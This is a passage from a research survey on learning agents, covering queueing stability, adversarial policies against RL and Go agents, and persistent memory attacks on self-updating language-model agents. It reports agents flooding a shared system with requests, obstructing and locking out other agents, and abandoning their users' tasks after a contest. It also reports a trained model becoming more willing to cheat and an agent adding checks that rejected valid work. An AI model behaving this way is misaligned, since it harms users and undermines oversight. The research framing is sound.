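This shows only that such a failure is possible. In the proof, an imaginary coordinator picks which light queues go to the fast server in each step, and real learners might never reach that arrangement. Still, no fixed multiple of capacity can guarantee stability when servers choose packets at random, whereas a factor of 2 is enough when they take the oldest packet first.

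The oldest-first rule works because a neglected queue's packets get older until they go ahead of everyone else's. The light queues then do worse at the fast server and learn to use the slow ones. The rule therefore works only if agents respond to it. If all the light queues always used the fast server, about 100 new packets would arrive there in each step, and no order of service could prevent a backlog because the server can process only one packet every two steps.

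Penalties can have a similar effect. *Strategic Behavior and No-Regret Learning in Queueing Systems* (Baudin, Scarsini and Venel, 2023) studies players who choose when to send jobs to a single server. Players want to avoid waiting in line, so they prefer to send jobs late, but any job that misses the deadline incurs a penalty and returns in the next period. The system is stable if the penalty is high enough. For learners, the penalty that guarantees stability depends on how many jobs are in the system.

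### Patient queues

A no-regret queue chooses servers by how often its packets would have got through at each one, ignoring how its choice now affects its priority later. *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) gives an example in which this is a mistake. Two queues each have an arrival rate of 0.51, and two servers have success rates of 1 and 0.49. Servers take the oldest packet first.

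If both queues always use the fast server, each clears about 0.5 packets a step. That is more than the 0.49 it could clear at the slow server, so neither has regret. Together they receive 1.02 packets a step and clear one, so their backlog grows by about 20 packets every thousand steps.

Suppose one queue now sends a tenth of its packets to the slow server. While both queues have a backlog, the fast server still processes one packet every step, because the other queue always uses it. The slow server adds an average of 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.049, for a total of 1.049 packets per step. This is more than the 1.02 that arrive, so the backlog stays bounded.

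When one queue leaves the fast server for a while, both queues end up better off, even though the fast server still looks better in any single step. The packets that queue holds back grow older, so they go first when it returns to the fast server. Gaitonde and Tardos report that in simulations EXP3, a standard no-regret algorithm, tends not to learn this strategy and keeps favoring the better short-term choice.

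They then assume that every queue is patient. Each one picks a fixed probability for each server so as to minimise the long-run growth of its own backlog, given what the others have picked. If a central scheduler could handle more than

$$\frac{e}{e-1} \approx 1.58$$

times the arrivals, every equilibrium among patient queues is stable. Stability has a weaker meaning here, which is that the age of each queue's oldest packet grows more slowly than time itself.

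When $n$ queues choose at random among $n$ perfect servers, some choose the same server and leave others idle. The probability that no queue chooses a given server is $(1-1/n)^n$, which approaches $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, as $n$ grows. About 63 per cent of the servers are therefore in use, so the backlog grows if each queue's arrival rate is above 0.63. No queue can improve matters by changing only its own probabilities. Yet if each queue had its own server, the system could handle any arrival rate below 1.

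Patience reduces the required capacity from 2 to 1.58 times the minimum, a much smaller gain than changing the servers' rule provides. Gaitonde and Tardos note that patience does not keep the system from failing when servers choose at random, so its benefit also depends on that rule.

The patient queues don't learn either. Their probabilities are fixed, and the theorem doesn't include a method for finding them. Sentenac, Boursier and Perchet argue in *Decentralized Learning in Online Queuing Systems* (2021) that selfish learners who minimise a patient form of regret may still be unstable at ratios up to 2. They designed a learning algorithm that is stable at any ratio above 1, but it requires the queues to cooperate.

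### A buffer for one packet

In the model so far, a server that fails to process a packet returns it at once. Real network servers can usually hold a few packets. *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers* (Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues, 2025) gives each server a buffer for one packet, which the server keeps trying to process. A server with a full buffer turns new packets away. A queue now counts a success when a server accepts its packet, even if the server has not yet processed it.

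Servers in this version choose at random among the packets they receive, and they don't need to know how old a packet is. Abel and colleagues nevertheless prove that no-regret queues are stable if total capacity is more than three times total arrivals and every arrival rate is below 0.5. They also show that no factor below 2 would always be enough.

Palma Foster and Tardos (2026), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge*, found the exact requirement. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the highest arrival rate of any queue, the system is stable when

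$$\sum_i \lambda_i < (1-\lambda_{\max})\sum_j \mu_j$$

and no weaker condition of this form would do. For $\lambda_{\max} = 0.5$ the factor is 2, and it approaches 1 as the busiest queue becomes lighter.

The proof is shorter than the one for servers without buffers. Let $\lambda$ and $\mu$ be the total arrival and success rates, and suppose the least busy server has a packet to work on for a fraction $b$ of the time. Every other server is at least as busy, so the servers together process at least $b\mu$ packets per step. For the remaining $1-b$ of the time, the least busy server would have accepted a packet from any queue, so a queue with low regret that always has packets to send must get at least about $1-b$ packets accepted per step.

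Palma Foster and Tardos track the total number of waiting packets plus $\mu$ times the length of the longest queue. When the longest queue is long enough, this quantity changes by at most about

$$(\lambda - b\mu) + \mu\big(\lambda_{\max} - (1-b)\big) = \lambda - (1-\lambda_{\max})\,\mu$$

per step. The unknown $b$ cancels, and the result is negative exactly when the condition above holds. Nothing in the argument depends on how a server chooses between packets.

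With buffers, the system of a million queues is safe even under random selection. Its total capacity is about 9,900 packets a step, only about 100 arrive, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is 0.02. The busy queue no longer has to compete for the fast server, because any slow server with an empty buffer will take its packet immediately. Adding buffers is a small change to the equipment, and in this system it makes the servers' priority rule unnecessary.

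These are worst-case results, and the queues that Abel and colleagues simulated did better. In a system with three queues and three servers, the backlog kept growing only when arrivals exceeded about 90 per cent of capacity.

### Learners against a fixed rule

Like the earlier cost guarantees, the theorems for several queues compare learners with a central scheduler, so they show that learners can be safe, but not that they do better than fixed agents. The scheduler's random timetable is itself a fixed policy, and if the queues shared it, they would need no more than the minimum capacity. But someone would have to know all the rates to write that timetable, and the rates would have to stay the same.

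With buffers, one can compare learning with a fixed rule directly. Take one queue with an arrival rate of 0.52 and two servers with success rates of 1/3. Without buffers, the queue could never clear more than a third of a packet per step, however many such servers it had. With buffers, it can alternate between the two. Each server then has two chances to finish before the next packet comes, and it succeeds with probability

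$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 0.56$$

This is above 0.52, so the backlog stays bounded. A queue that picks one of the two servers at random at each step also has no regret, but the servers accept only half its packets, so its backlog grows by about 20 packets every thousand steps.

Palma Foster and Tardos prove that taking identical servers in turn is the best policy for a single queue that always has packets to send. They also prove that a no-regret learner clears at least 77 per cent as many packets as the best policy, whatever the servers' success rates. EXP3, a no-regret learner, seems to do little better than the minimum that no regret guarantees. With three servers whose success rates were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, it cleared about 0.606 packets a step, almost exactly the guaranteed minimum for those rates. No policy could clear more than 0.685.

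Learning also performs poorly at first. When Palma Foster and Tardos simulated queues with arrival rates just below the guaranteed minimum, the backlog rose sharply while the learner explored, then gradually fell to a steady level. With less spare capacity, the peak was higher and the decline took longer.

The case for learning is stronger when a server fails. Suppose that, in the original model without buffers, two queues each have an arrival rate of 0.3 and three servers have success rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. A fixed plan that gives each queue its own fast server works well until one of those servers fails completely. The queue assigned to it then grows by about 300 packets every thousand steps. The two working servers have a combined capacity of 1.3, slightly more than twice the total arrival rate, so the theorem guarantees that no-regret queues would keep the backlog bounded if servers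 take the oldest packet first. But a fixed rule such as "try the next server after ten failures in a row" would also move the queue away from the broken server, without any learning.

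## Whether training prepares agents for disturbances and hostile agents

Agents can learn a rule such as "try the next server after ten failures" by practising on simulated failures in training, so a programmer doesn't have to write it. If they stop learning once deployed, their robustness depends on whether the learned rules still work in conditions that the training left out.

The cause of the new conditions matters a great deal, because a hostile agent can search for another agent's particular weaknesses, while a sensor fault occurs regardless of them.

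### Thirteen kinds of disturbance

The drone tests by Li and colleagues were part of a much larger study of 82,620 experiments. They trained teams of agents on 18 tasks: six for pairs of robot hands, six for small drones, three for traffic and three for voltage control on a power grid. For each task they made 34 versions of the training set-up by changing one setting at a time, and trained each version from five random starting points. Then they froze the policies and scored each one 27 times, once with no disturbance and twice for each of 13 disturbances, once for robustness and once for resilience.

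Six of the disturbances corrupted the agents' observations, and six corrupted their actions. The corruption could be random noise, an attack that did as much damage as possible at each moment, or an attack trained to do the most damage over a whole run. Li and colleagues applied each kind lightly to every agent or more heavily to one. The remaining disturbance changed the environment, for instance by enlarging the obstacles or raising the demand for electricity.

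Policies that did well without disturbances also tended to do well under mild ones and to recover well afterwards. This link weakened steadily as the disturbances did more damage. Li and colleagues measured how closely the weakening followed the damage, and report correlations of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. Some weakening is bound to happen, because a very mild disturbance hardly changes the task, so a policy's score under it is almost its ordinary score. The finding still matters because designers often have only the ordinary score, which is a reasonable guide to how agents will cope with slightly noisy sensors but a poor guide to how they will cope with a serious attack.

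Robustness to one kind of disturbance was also a poor predictor of robustness to another. Policies that handled corrupted observations did not reliably handle corrupted actions or a changed environment, and policies that handled light noise on every agent did not necessarily handle heavy interference on one. A team of drones that passes every test with noisy sensors may therefore still fail when one motor malfunctions.

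One of the study's three learning algorithms, MADDPG, adds random noise to agents' actions throughout training, and its policies coped best when something interfered with their actions. The other two coped better with corrupted observations. At least in MADDPG's case, training seems to have prepared the agents for the kind of disturbance it resembled. Training did not prepare the drones that overshot their goal after a disturbance, because they had learned to fly in from farther away.

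### Settings that make policies sturdier

Choosing the best combination of settings for each task raised robustness by 34.78 per cent, resilience by 60.34 per cent and ordinary performance by 52.60 per cent on average. Li and colleagues measure these gains against the gap between an untrained policy and one trained with the default settings. If the untrained policy scores 0 and the default one 100, a gain of 34.78 per cent means a score of about 135. In nine of the 18 tasks, changing a single setting had more effect than switching to a different learning algorithm.

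These averages are probably too optimistic for a new system, because Li and colleagues chose the best settings using the same scores they then reported. With so many versions, some will look good by luck. As a partial check, they applied the chosen settings to ERNIE, a training method designed for robustness. Robustness rose by 65.83 per cent and resilience by 82.96 per cent, so the gains were not all luck, but the settings still came from the same group of environments.

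Early stopping was one of the most reliable improvements. Ordinary performance levels off at some point in training, but robustness and resilience keep changing because the policy is still changing in ways that barely affect the training reward. The last version of a policy may therefore be more fragile than an earlier one. Li and colleagues tested the policies at intervals and kept the version with the highest combined score for ordinary performance, robustness and resilience. Compared with keeping the last version, this raised robustness by 13.62 per cent, resilience by 2.48 per cent and ordinary performance by 2.85 per cent.

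This kind of early stopping requires disturbance tests during training, so someone must choose the disturbances in advance. Since robustness to one kind of disturbance carries over poorly to another, the version that scores best on these tests may do no better than the others on an unforeseen disturbance. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) also picks which version to release this way, for agents that plan routes around one another, using performance under attack instead of ordinary reward.

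Giving each agent its own neural network also often helped. Many designers let all the agents in a team share one, which speeds up training because every agent's experience improves the same policy. But sharing makes it harder for agents to specialise, and a disturbance that misleads one agent can mislead all the others in the same way. Sharing did help in the traffic tasks, where the agents have similar observations and goals.

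In other benchmarks, the effect of separate networks varied greatly by task, although the scores measure only ordinary performance. Separate networks raised the score from about 12,300 to 17,300 when several agents controlled different joints of a simulated four-legged robot, but lowered it from 18.6 to 11.6 in a small StarCraft battle.

Li and colleagues report no comparison of the policies with untrained agents or with agents that kept learning, so it is unclear how much of the policies' robustness came from learning.

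### Opponents trained to exploit a fixed agent

Random faults are a fairly gentle test. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents solely to beat one particular agent, the victim. The victims were simulated robots that had learned contests such as sumo and penalty kicks through self-play, in which they played against earlier versions of their opponents.

Gleave and colleagues froze each victim's policy, $\pi_v$, before training the attacker. Let $T(s, a, a_v)$ give the probabilities of the next state when the attacker takes action $a$ and the victim takes action $a_v$ in state $s$. From the attacker's side, the game then follows the rule

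$$T_\alpha(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\,T(s, a, a_v)\,\big]$$

Nothing on the right-hand side changes with experience, so this rule stays the same however long the attacker trains. Agents that learn together keep changing the problem each of them faces. Freezing the victim removes this difficulty for the attacker, which can then learn by any method that works for a single learner.

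In one contest, a runner tries to get past a blocker. Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker to play the blocker. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker won 86 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker, though it had less than 3 per cent as much training as the runner.

Unfamiliarity alone does not explain why the runner lost to the attacker, since a blocker that lay completely limp won less than 1 per cent of the time. The attack depended on what the runner observed. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, it won 99 per cent of its contests with the attacker, although it did much worse against a normal blocker.

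Even highly skilled agents can be vulnerable to hostile opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. They blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker, which lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a threat KataGo failed to foresee. The second attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and was trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

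The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats the best humans, but amateur players can easily beat the attacker, much as in rock-paper-scissors. In theory, an idealised form of self-play in a two-player zero-sum game leads to an equilibrium where no opponent can exploit either player. KataGo's actual training evidently did not reach such an equilibrium, even though it produced superb play against normal opponents.

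### Retraining against the attacker

The natural remedy is to train the victim against its attacker. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, the attacker's share of wins fell from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent. But a new attacker, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the old one had. It lay down and tripped the runner, whereas the old one had won without touching it.

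Retraining only against the attacker also left the runner unable to deal with a normal blocker. Training against both kinds of opponent worked better, but normal blockers still won 57 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go programs. In the first, KataGo's developer had started some training games from hand-made positions that contained the dangerous rings. The second alternated for nine rounds between training a defender to beat the latest attacker and training an attacker to beat the new defender. The third used a different type of neural network. All three defended programs remained vulnerable to attackers trained against them afterwards. The table gives the attackers' win rates at different amounts of search, meaning the number of steps the defending program spends exploring possible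 continuations before each move.

| Defence | Defender's search steps per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, late 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks still used rings, in slightly different shapes. A person who understands one ring can handle the others, but the programs had apparently learned to recognise particular examples rather than the general idea.

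The defences did make attacks more expensive. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round defender won only 4 per cent when the defender searched for 4,096 steps. The original ring attack had won 97 per cent at that level against the undefended program. (The attacker that still won 42 per cent at 65,536 steps needed about a quarter of the computing power spent on the defender.)

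Tseng and colleagues also found that learning to resist any fixed attack took little computing power. Over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much. This is a fairly good argument for letting a defender keep learning while it is in use, since real attackers would then do the work of finding the attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest such a defence but did not test it. The defender would have to suffer some losses before it could learn from them, and the attacker could keep learning too. Developers of safety-critical systems also have a reason to avoid this defence, because, as Gleave and colleagues note, they normally check a model and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

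Training against a wider variety of opponents seems to prepare agents better for hostile ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze agents that had been trained against populations of opponents, then trained new opponents to exploit them. Almost all the frozen agents were harder to exploit than an agent trained in single-player mode.

How robust an agent looks also depends on how thoroughly it is tested. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 trained attackers, each with different training settings. Settings that produced a strong attacker against one defence often failed against another. Some earlier studies had used as few as 30 attackers, so a defence in those studies may have looked strong only because nobody had trained an attacker that could beat it. Tests with scripted attackers can be even more misleading. In simulated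 network defence, *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) found that trained attackers did significantly more harm to defenders than scripted ones.

More training does not always help agents recover. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of a poker-playing agent's options at important moments. The adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Extended training did not restore the agents' performance, which may be partly because no policy could do as well without the missing options.

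In cooperative tasks, some attacks have no defence. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) includes a game where a hostile partner refuses to collect coins, so every agent it plays with scores zero. The paper's more useful attackers look for weaknesses without sabotaging the task. One found that an agent expected everyone to pass each other clockwise, and got in its way by moving differently. Training with these attackers produced more robust agents.

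The most encouraging result for training comes from negotiation. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a medium-sized language model to bargain, with rewards based on the deals it struck. The trained model earned more than twice what much larger models did, and it still performed well against hostile counterparts and against stronger ones it had not encountered in training. But the hostile counterparts were only told to be hostile, which is a milder test than counterparts trained to find this agent's weaknesses. The training also rewarded only the agent's own gains, and similar business training left Claude Opus 4.7 harder to cheat but more willing to cheat others.

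### One liar among four scouts

Hostile agents can also do harm by giving false information. Anthropic tested how well its models cope with this. In each run, a model made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it could not see. It relied on overlapping reports from four scripted scouts, each covering part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decisions, and nobody warned the model that a source might be unreliable.

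Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" starts the same way, but ignores a scout as soon as its reports contradict those of two others, because a contradiction between only two scouts would not reveal which was lying. Suppose one route takes 25 minutes and another takes 20. Three honest scouts report 20 minutes for the faster route, and the liar reports 60. The average is 30, so "trust everyone" picks the slower route every time the liar does this. "Learn who lies" can make that mistake only until it identifies the liar.

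A simplified calculation shows how quickly that can happen. If the liar lies about a fraction $q$ of the decisions, and two honest scouts always report on the same facts, it escapes detection for $n$ decisions with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

The chance that a scout has not yet lied after five decisions is 59 per cent if it lies a tenth of the time, and 3 per cent if it lies half the time. Frequent lying does more damage to a listener that trusts everyone, but a listener that keeps track of past lies detects the liar sooner.

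As the lying became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62. Newer models generally closed more of the gap in accuracy between trusting every report and knowing exactly whom to trust. The models' weights did not change during the test, so any learning took place in the conversation, and the differences between models must come from their earlier training. Anthropic does not say whether that training included practice with liars, so the improvement may simply reflect greater general ability.

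This scout lied at a constant rate. A real adversary would probably be harder to catch, because it could report honestly until the listener trusted it, then lie once about the decision that mattered most. A listener using "Learn who lies" would have no defence against that first lie.

Making agents generally more suspicious would create a different problem. An agent that dismisses every report that disagrees with the majority would catch the lying scout, but it would fail another of Anthropic's tests. In that test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were each known to a single agent. To succeed, the agents had to volunteer what only they knew, and the others had to believe them against the apparent consensus. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the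 time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

### Teaching a learner the wrong lesson

A listener that learns whom to trust can also learn the wrong thing. Suppose the north bridge takes 30 minutes to cross and the south bridge takes 35, and a driver keeps a running estimate of each time. Each new report moves the relevant estimate a tenth of the way towards the reported time. If a hostile program sends two false reports that the north crossing took 60 minutes, the estimate for the north bridge rises from 30 to 33 and then to 35.7, so the south bridge now looks slightly faster.

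The driver now takes the south bridge, finds that it takes 35 minutes as expected, and has no reason to return to the north bridge. Unless the driver receives further reports or occasionally tries the north bridge again, the estimate for it will stay wrong, and the two false reports will add five minutes to the trip every day. A driver who didn't learn and always followed the latest report would lose time on only two mornings, and one who always took the north bridge would lose none.

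An attacker can harm a learning agent without lying to it. Gleave and colleagues' runner lost its ability to deal with a normal blocker after practising against one strange opponent. An agent that learned during use could suffer the same loss if a hostile agent took up enough of its experience, and it would keep playing badly against other agents after the attacker left.

In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe how attacks can last longer on language-model agents that update themselves than on fixed ones. If a hostile message misleads a fixed agent, the effect normally ends when the operator resets the session. An agent that updates itself may store the message in memory, build it into a tool or train on it, so that it remains after the reset. Agents that share memories can pass it on to one another. A bad memory may also influence which later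 experiences the agent learns from, so that the original error grows.

Lin and colleagues tested 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source framework for agents that update themselves. The harmful content persisted in all 40 cases, and the framework's security scanner blocked only one. These figures are hard to reconcile exactly, but by either one the scanner made almost no difference. Content that persists does not necessarily cause damage, and because the result comes from one framework rather than a population of agents, it doesn't show how far such content would spread in a group. Design also seems to matter, since Lin and colleagues counted 3.5 times as many exposed areas in Hermes as in OpenClaw, a framework that adds self-updating to an otherwise ordinary agent.

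Recovery from an attack depends on where the agent stored what it learned. An operator who finds a false note in an agent's memory can delete it and keep the rest. Changes to a model's weights are much harder to separate, because the same weights hold what the agent learned from the attacker and from everyone else, and restoring an older copy of the model removes both.

Fixed agents also have the advantage here that an operator can compare them with a version known to be sound. An agent that may rewrite any part of itself can also change its own checks. A designer can prevent this by keeping the checks outside the agent's reach, as with Gordon's model checker, but a checker of that kind would not catch a false belief about which bridge is faster.

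## What experiments with language-model agents show

Language-model agents can learn after deployment through changes to their notes, instructions, tools and skills (reusable written procedures), and occasionally to their weights. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), also includes systems that reassign roles within a team or change which agents work together.

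Most experiments keep the model's weights fixed and let the agents change only their notes, instructions or code. Some only give the agents a record of earlier rounds to reread.

### What single agents gain and lose

A group inherits the faults of its members, so it helps to know how well a single agent learns. The earlier example of an agent that learned to ask questions and then largely stopped came from an experiment by Chen and colleagues, which tested three methods of learning with frozen weights. ReasoningBank stores notes on past tasks and retrieves the one whose task looks most similar to the current one. GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the prompt. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the stored files and the code that runs the agent.

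The agent, built on Gemini 3.6 Flash, worked through four sequences of tasks in blocks of 50. Nobody told it when the type of task changed. The table gives average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from the 62 per cent the agent scored before it had learned anything.

| Method | Gain on a task type just after practising it | Harm to other task types | Net gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
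| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

All three methods beat the fixed agent by only a few points on average. In the sequence where only the subject of the database questions changed, they made little difference or slightly worsened the results. The method that learned the most also worsened results the most elsewhere.

Some of this harm affected tasks the agent had not yet seen. After two blocks of database work, GEPA had filled the prompt with instructions to explore the data first. Chen and colleagues then tested that agent on requests with missing details, where it should have asked the user. Its accuracy was 6.8 points lower than without any learning. This matters for robustness because an unforeseen disturbance is also a task the agent has not practised.

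Separate notes avoid some of these problems, since a note affects only the tasks it is retrieved for. But ReasoningBank retrieves notes by similarity, and similar requests can need opposite responses. By the end of two sequences, it retrieved a note from tasks where asking for details was a mistake for 52 per cent of the requests with missing details.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, tested whether agents lost abilities when they changed their workflows, skills, weights or memories. In the workflow test, an agent began with a procedure for simple customer-service tasks and then revised it using its failures on complex ones. The agent kept adding checks that each made sense for the failure that prompted it, but together the checks began to reject valid actions and end tasks that the agent could still have completed.

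A second version of the agent had to preserve the main features of its original procedure while it learned. Afterwards, it scored 52.8 per cent on the simple tasks, against 41.8 per cent for the unrestricted version, and it also did better on the complex ones. Because both versions had learned, the 11-point gap measures the benefit of restricting changes, not the loss from learning. Similar protection for skills and weights made a difference of only 0.1 to 2.6 points.

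Yu and colleagues also give a simple model of forgetting. Suppose an agent's settings are already as good as possible for its old tasks. It then takes a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that most quickly reduces its errors on new tasks. For small steps, the errors on old tasks rise by about

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

where $g$ is the slope of the new tasks' errors and $H$ measures how sharply the old tasks' errors rise as the settings change. Halving the step cuts the damage to a quarter and the progress to about half. But a second half-step in the same direction takes the agent as far as one full step would have, with the same damage. Slower learning therefore only postpones the forgetting. Avoiding it means choosing changes that the old tasks are not sensitive to, which is what the restricted agents tried to do. The formula suits weights better than prompts, because a rewritten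 instruction is rarely a small step.

### A growing team of specialists

*EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose surroundings kept expanding. In one part, a lead agent with no tools of its own had to delegate each task to specialists, such as one for email and one for databases. New specialists joined in stages. The weights stayed fixed, but the system could learn from practice tasks at each stage.

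On 148 office tasks, Meta-Harness raised the share completed from 8.8 to 18.5 per cent. On a second set of 63 tasks, the share fell from 4.2 to 3.2 per cent, a difference of less than one task. The gains on the office tasks came mainly from better delegation. Learning raised the share of required specialists that the lead agent called on from 79 per cent to as much as 89 per cent.

An agent that learns nothing can still get worse when the group around it changes. On the second set of tasks, adding specialists cut a fixed system's performance on earlier tasks by about a third, although every specialist it had used before was still available. Ke and colleagues traced such failures on the office tasks and found that the lead agent more often stopped calling specialists it had used successfully than got distracted by the new ones.

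Whether new specialists arrive gradually or all at once may also matter. When Meta-Harness practised with the full team from the start, the system completed 20.3 per cent of the office tasks, 1.8 points more than when specialists joined in stages. Ke and colleagues conclude that a changing team makes coordination harder to learn, but the evidence is thin because the difference is smaller than the 2.5-point spread they report for the staged version. They also always introduced the most widely needed specialists first, so the experiment does not test other orders of arrival.

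### Crowded queues and conflicting instructions

The team in *EVOHARNESSBENCH* had one agent in charge. Anthropic studied agents without a leader in two experiments that it published in August 2026.

In the first, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Requesting access more often helps one agent get ahead, but once all the agents do it, none of them gains and the requests clog the system.

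Anthropic attributes failures like this partly to how alike the agents are. When 30 copies of one model started building a game at the same time, 18 of them picked the same name for their branch of the code. Agents this similar can overload a shared system without learning anything from one another, because they start with the same idea. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing, though the agents would also have to be willing to follow them.

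In the second experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they interfered with one another's work. Some groups later worked out that the instructions conflicted and agreed to stop.

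Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. Mythos 5 agents ended 98 per cent of their episodes in a truce. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended when one agent locked the others out, or never ended. A truce did not always serve the users equally. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set.

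Within an episode, agents found out about one another and changed their behaviour. But the differences between models existed before the episode began, as in Anthropic's test with the lying scout, so the 98 per cent figure is weak evidence about learning during use. An experiment could measure such learning by letting some agents carry notes between episodes and comparing them with agents that start afresh each time.

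### Groups with and without memory

Few studies make this kind of comparison. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for single agents that improve themselves, leaves groups of such agents as an open question. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of agents and environments that adapt to one another, found that earlier surveys covered the subject only patchily.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment to vary memory in a group. Two or three copies of a model played one of four games for up to 500 rounds. In each game, an agent earns more in a single round by cheating, but everyone earns more over time if they all cooperate. The agents could see the choices from a set number of previous rounds, between 0 and 80. Nothing else about them could change. The table shows their cooperation rates, in per cent, for five of the 28 combinations of model and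 game.

| Game and model | No memory | Last 2 rounds | Last 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 92.1 | 20.6 |
| Traveler's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25.9 | 88.9 | 8.0 |
| Public goods game, Llama-4-Scout-17B | 3.8 | 82.6 | 45.8 |
| Trust game, Gemma-3-12B | 1.4 | 51.2 | 9.5 |
| Public goods game, Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

A short memory greatly increased cooperation, because an agent that cannot remember being cheated cannot respond to it. With long memories, cooperation often fell again. Liu and colleagues count 18 combinations with this "memory curse" and 10 in which cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or above. Some of the 18 were very mild, such as Mistral-7B in the trust game, where cooperation fell from 37.8 per cent with a memory of two rounds to 34.8 per cent with 80. Cooperation was often still higher with a long memory than with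 none, as in the third and fourth rows.

The likely explanation is that agents with long memories recover more slowly from a single act of cheating. If one agent cheats once and its partner retaliates, both acts drop out of a two-round memory almost immediately. They stay in an 80-round memory for 80 rounds, and each further retaliation extends the bad record. Results also varied more with long memories. Across three repeats of the public goods game with Llama-4-Scout, the standard deviation was 24 points with an 80-round memory, compared with 0.2 points with a two-round memory.

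Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the record or its contents had reduced cooperation. In the trust game, they still showed agents 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everybody cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. An operator could restore cooperation in a group by editing its memories this way, but a falsely friendly history would presumably also make the agents easier to cheat.

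When a Llama-4-Scout agent with two rounds of memory played the trust game against one with 80 rounds, the short-memory agent's cooperation rate was 28 percentage points higher. In three-player groups, replacing short-memory agents with long-memory ones lowered the group's earnings.

Models tended to cooperate less when they deliberated more. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds of memory always cooperated when it answered directly, but only 6.9 per cent of the time when it had to write out its reasoning first. Training can increase cooperation. After Liu and colleagues updated the weights of Mistral-7B using examples of reasoning about future rewards, it cooperated at least 92 per cent of the time in three of the games. In the traveler's dilemma, its cooperation rate rose from about 25 per cent or less to between 71 and 98 per cent, depending on the length of its memory.

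Hishiki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, found a similar pattern in a larger setting, where agents moved around a plane and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Cooperation collapsed under long memory when the agents had been assigned a mix of personalities. Gemini agents without assigned personalities mostly kept cooperating, so the effect of memory depends partly on the agents.

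These experiments measure cooperation, which is not always good. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs needed memory to sustain their cartel, and a memory curse among sellers would help their customers. Liu and colleagues did not introduce a disturbance and then remove it, so their results are evidence only about recovery from the agents' own lapses. The seven models they tested are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

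### Memory in teams with a common goal

When agents work towards the same goal, memory has mostly helped or made no clear difference. In *LEGOMem* (2025), a team of agents that automates office work kept a memory of procedures from past tasks. On the hardest tasks, the share of steps that failed fell from 27.5 to 22.5 per cent. Memory mattered most for the agent that planned the work and assigned it to the others.

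Whether agents should share a memory depends on what they need from one another. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested agents that needed information from a partner. They succeeded together in 49 of 50 runs with a shared memory and in none with private memories, and a second implementation gave almost the same result. The agents kept writing to their private memories, so they had lost a way to communicate rather than the ability to remember.

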